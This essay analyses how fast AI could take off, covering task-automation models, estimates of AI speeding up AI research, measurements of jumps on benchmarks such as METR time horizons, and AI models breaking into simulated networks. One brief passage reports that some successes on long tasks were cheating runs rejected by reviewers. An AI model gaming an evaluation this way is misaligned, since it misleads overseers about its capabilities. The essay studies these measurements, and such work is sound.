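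A gradual start can still lead to a very steep rise. As in the job with ten tasks, the part that people still do sets the limit. If AI does a share *f* of equally long research tasks instantly, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The last column shows what happens if AI is only ten times as fast as people at the tasks it does:

| Share of tasks AI does | Speed-up if AI takes no time | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast as people |
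|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

In the middle column, going from 90% to 99% matters far more than going from 0% to 50%. The formula has no threshold, and AI's share of the work can rise smoothly.

Feedback makes the rise steeper. In a hypothetical case, researchers without AI's help would need ten years to automate all their tasks, at a constant ten percentage points a year. If each newly automated task speeds up the rest of the work, as in the middle column, they need only five years. Automating the first half of the tasks takes 45 months, the next 40% takes just over 14 months, and the last 10% takes 18 days.

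The 18 days is only illustrative, since the last tasks may be the hardest to automate and AI takes time to do its share. But the example shows how someone could watch AI's role in research grow steadily for years and still have very little time at the end.

In his 2023 Open Philanthropy report on takeoff, Tom Davidson built a much more detailed model of this kind. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks in both research and the wider economy, and the resulting progress helps it take over more. Progress is continuous throughout, but his best guess was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years. He estimated that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, which implies average growth of about 22-fold a year.

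### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed outside evidence about a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying staffing, computing power, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

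The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold if one includes other companies' models. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for those conclusions.

AI progress could speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If the acceleration came from a new way of training AI, it would have little to do with AI improving itself. METR also thought other causes had probably mattered more than AI doing research in late 2025.

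In the AI Futures Project forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate AI's own contribution to progress. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

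Progress can surprise forecasters without being a jump. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models show progress continuing at a faster pace, which rules out the possibility that the company made a single leap with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate. He notes that someone who looks only at public models could argue for the single leap.

Anthropic's figures for code also show a steep rise in several steps. Compared with 2021–2024, each contributor added 2.5 times as much code by the end of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. Much of the extra code may be long-winded or barely useful, so these figures exaggerate the gain in research. But AI was evidently giving some help well before the largest increases.

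### From faster researchers to faster progress

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of AI progress. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

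Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling that rate with no extra experiments takes nine times as much labour (3²). She gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. Her best guess is higher, at about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

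Combining her assumptions with the simple task model gives these figures, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

| Share of research tasks AI does | Speed of researchers | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 times | 5.5 times |

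Because research also needs experiments and computing power, the late rise is much less sharp. When AI's share of tasks goes from 90% to 99%, researchers become ten times as fast, but overall progress becomes only about 2.6 times as fast. People could also easily underestimate AI's role. In the table, overall progress is only 20% faster when AI does half of all research tasks, a gain that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

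If Lifland and colleagues are right about the 1.7-fold speed-up, then in this model AI already does the equivalent of about 83% of research tasks, which would put Anthropic near the steep part of the curve. But the model is too crude for the exact percentage to be reliable, because real tasks overlap and AI does some of them badly.

### Reasons for scepticism

Self-reports deserve particular caution because programmers in METR's earlier trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. In April 2026 Anthropic published a survey in which employees typically estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the question was, how long people spent answering it and whether Anthropic considered the survey meaningful. Cotra's calculation depends on METR's estimate and her assumptions about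 how research works, though not on employees' opinions.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. A researcher gains a lot from three or four AI agents working on different parts of a problem, but few people can find useful work every day for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could for 300. The agents also tend to have similar ideas and compete for the same computers to run experiments.

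Lambert thinks AI is good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, whereas the best researchers have to balance many goals at once. More than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. People will also keep deciding which projects get computing power.

Lambert wrote before METR reported its findings. Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers, where Lambert would expect AI to do best, so his view is still plausible for the harder parts of research. But he and Christiano agree that the process starts with AI that helps researchers before it can replace them.

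### How long the gradual part lasts

The evidence so far favours Christiano on this point. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic while people still do part of the work. In 2022 he also predicted, more specifically, that once AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be worth at least several hundred billion dollars a year in other fields. His median estimate was about $1 trillion.

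OpenAI and Anthropic together now sell about $130 billion a year, and AI's contribution at Anthropic is approaching a doubling. Customers presumably get more value than they pay for, and other companies sell AI too, so the lower figure may be about right. A trillion dollars looks too high unless customers get several times the value they pay for. AI may therefore be speeding up its own development somewhat earlier, relative to its effects elsewhere, than Christiano expected.

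The remaining time could be short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all of the forecasters expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees reported that AI sped up their coding only about 1.25-fold. If the forecast is right, AI will have gone from giving modest help to replacing the best researchers in little more than two years.

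## Measuring jumps in AI performance since 2018

If AI went from giving modest help to replacing the best researchers in about two years, the rise would be very steep, but it wouldn't have to include a jump. AI Impacts distinguishes a jump from a steep rise by counting how many years earlier a new record came than the trend predicted. This method also works on AI itself, provided one states the trend before looking at the new data point.

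AI Impacts had already tested two AI series for jumps. One tracked the rating of the best chess program on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. Between 1984 and 2018, that rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. The list covers only programs that the association can run on ordinary computers, so it leaves out AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

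The other was ImageNet, a yearly competition to label photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by so much that most of the field soon switched to deep learning. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years early, or about four if errors were instead expected to shrink by a constant percentage each year.

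This test was weak because two competitions are too few to establish a trend. On the straight-line version, it also couldn't have shown a jump of more than ten years, because that would have required a gain of more than 26.4 points and only 25.8 were left. A perfect score would have been 9.75 years early.

### GPT-3

The largest language model in February 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. A year later the largest was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, and about four months after that GPT-3 had 175 billion. At the previous rate, this last tenfold increase would have taken eleven or twelve months, so GPT-3 reached its size seven or eight months ahead of the trend. However, its loss was close to the value extrapolated from smaller models.

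In the forum discussion of Sempere's survey, one participant considered GPT-3 almost a textbook case of continuous progress, because OpenAI had found a law relating loss to scale, tried it on a bigger model and seen it hold. Another replied that only the size and timing of GPT-3's improvement on the best previous loss should matter, not the law or what the researchers expected. The answer was that any jump along a predicted curve must come from a jump in spending, which people can forecast separately.

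Another participant thought loss was too narrow a test, because GPT-3 could be on trend in loss and still be a jump in reasoning, common sense or writing code. They thought a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, but doubted that GPT-3 was such a jump.

AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity doesn't depend on what caused the departure from trend, so a jump caused by a sudden increase in spending can count. The scaling law still gave people some warning, because anyone who knew it could have predicted roughly what loss a model with 175 billion parameters would reach. But they couldn't have used it to predict when someone would pay for such a model, or that the model would be able to add three-digit numbers.

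### The length of task AI can complete

The best-known current series is METR's *time horizon*. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually by paying people to attempt them. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, as explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

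A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person. The AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds. An AI with a two-hour horizon still can't do everything a person does in two hours, because the test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most office work depends on other people and on knowing the background.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The horizon had grown 2.25-fold, or by 1.17 doublings. METR had published three doubling times just before the release of Opus 4.6, and the size of the jump depends on which of them one extends:

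| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Progress in Opus 4.6's gain | How early it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 7.5 months | 5 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 3.4 months | 1 month |

The uncertainty in the measurement is larger still. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 is right, Opus 4.6 could have arrived anywhere from two and a half months behind the trend since 2023 to thirteen months ahead of it.

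Progress in 2026 surprised Cotra. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. METR released new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so AI had reached the top of Cotra's range more than a month before the end of the year, although METR had added longer tasks in the meantime.

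The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error changes the size of a jump only if it affects some models more than others. For example, in March METR fixed a mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones. The correction cut recent results by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

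Cheating is another source of error, mainly in measurements of strong models. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Some doublings of the time horizon also represent more progress than others. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. This may explain part of the fast growth since 2024.

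From OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, at 121 minutes, to Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon doubled about every 158 days. Ending the comparison with Opus 4.6 instead gives a doubling time of about 115 days, so growth on this harder stretch doesn't settle the matter.

### Faster growth or a jump

Most analysts describe a change in the growth rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), Greenblatt put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought companies might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 by greatly expanding *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. They did expand it, and several also trained models much bigger than GPT-4, but he saw no very large jumps.

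The forum post *METR Time Horizons* likewise attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once such training used a sizeable share of computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

Epoch AI looked for a jump more formally, using four measures: METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems), and its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The mathematics index uses a method from school examinations. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model by finding the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. Models given different tests can then be placed on one scale.

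Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On the three measures that showed acceleration, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

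That is a break in level as well as in growth, and it resembles the historical pattern in which a jump marks the start of faster progress. But the evidence for the break in level is weaker than the evidence for the break in growth, because on any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves with no jump predicted about as well. Companies also made several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so it is hard to credit any one of them.

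WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work companies train their models to do. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The other three measures cover mainly programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

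Combining benchmarks doesn't create a natural unit of ability, either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether one more point on an AI index always represents the same improvement. Without such a scale, he argues, people can't settle whether a model was a big leap or a small increment. This objection is strongest for comparisons across years and matters less for two models released within weeks of each other and given the same tests.

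AI models do considerably worse at real work than their test scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The gap may exist because real work is messier than a benchmark, but in that case AI performance could jump on one without jumping on the other.

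### Breaking into simulated networks

The most abrupt recent change is in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks for an AI to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in.

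AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are good evidence that its true success rate is above about 78%.

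The test attacks were easier than a real one in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, and both models did original security research during the tests.

It isn't possible to say how many months or years early this was, because the two ranges have no common scale of difficulty. Runs on Zero Energy are also scored as success or failure, which can make steady improvement on an attack with many steps look like a sudden jump. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so another company may have had a model that would have succeeded half the time.

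But the result surprised AISI, which had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", as quoted by Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the harder ranges, said that organizations must now reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AI went from defeating a weak network to defeating a hardened one in eight months, which is a jump for a company that renews its security every few years, even if the underlying progress was continuous.

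### A yardstick in months

None of these series contains a known jump of ten years, but AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is far too high for AI. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold increase. If an AI that can do one-hour tasks were replaced overnight by one that can do tasks as long as a person's whole career, about 80,000 working hours, the jump would be 16.3 doublings. That is nine and a half years of progress, which still falls short of the threshold.

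At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be a gain of about 11 billion-fold. AI that could do tasks that take a person a working week would have to jump to tasks that take a person more than 200 million years. Any jump that mattered for safety would end far short of that, so we learn almost nothing from finding no jumps this large.

A threshold in months would be more useful. The table shows how much longer a model's horizon would have to be than the trend predicts for the day of its release:

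| How early the model is | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 10 years | 145,000 times | 11 billion times |

A reasonable rule would be to call a six-month jump moderate and a twelve-month jump large. The leading companies are usually within a few months of one another, so a model that arrives six months early is probably ahead of anything its rivals have. Christiano expected AI's impact to double in twelve months near the human level, so a twelve-month jump would skip the system with half the impact, which he expected people to see first.

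By this rule AlexNet was a large jump, which seems right for the result that started the deep learning boom. GPT-3 was a moderate jump in size but barely a jump in loss. Opus 4.6 wasn't a jump on the best estimate, though the measurement was too imprecise to rule out a large one. A jump should count as robust only if its whole confidence interval is above the threshold, and METR's intervals are currently too wide for most models to qualify.

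AI Impacts' base rates can't be applied to the lower threshold, because AI Impacts counted only jumps of more than ten years and not how often an ordinary technology gets six or twelve months ahead of its trend. Such small jumps are probably common, so AI could produce many of them without being unusual. Each could still matter, because so much happens in AI in a year.

### How the test can mislead

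Even with a better threshold, the test can hide a real jump or produce a false one:

| Problem | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The best models get nearly everything right, so the benchmark is saturated | Hides a jump |
| Few models have results | Hides a jump |
| Analysts choose the trend after seeing the new result | Either, depending on the choice |
| Only complete success counts | Exaggerates a jump |
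| One developer starts training for the benchmark | Exaggerates a jump |
| Many researchers compete for the record | Smooths progress on that benchmark |

Because of saturation, METR's chart can't show whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap or on trend. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to test on people. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them.

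METR also warns that its results aren't a complete record of the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among those without a published horizon in August. These gaps can hide a jump, because the test subtracts the time since the last result. If horizons grow tenfold between two results a year apart, the new result falls exactly on a trend that doubles every 3.6 months, whether the gain came in six small steps or all at once. People outside a company face the same gap when it withholds models.

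The choice of tasks can also unintentionally shift the trend. When METR moved to its current set of tasks in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so a model that had appeared ahead of the old trend could fit the new one.

Researchers' incentives make smooth progress on a benchmark harder to interpret. Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that ImageNet's curve looks smooth partly because people were trying to beat the record. He could list only about ten important sources of improvement, which seems too few to produce such a smooth curve. More computing power explains some of the smoothness. But researchers whose new idea falls just short of the record also have good reason to keep adding known tricks until they beat it,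 which puts small gains between the larger ones.

One commenter agreed, but didn't think this made a jump just before AGI any less likely. The commenter argued that ImageNet had tracked progress in deep learning for only a few years before the important work moved elsewhere, and that the same could happen to any benchmark. Another commenter expected a great many people to be working on small improvements to whatever leads to AGI, so the same incentives should make progress there smooth too.

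Christiano's argument relies on this kind of competition, which does make progress smoother where developers can see the measure and profit from improving it. The argument is much less reassuring about abilities that nobody is tracking. For example, Zero Energy was a new range with no public record for developers to improve on, and OpenAI's models went from never beating it to always beating it, although pass-or-fail scoring could account for much of that change.
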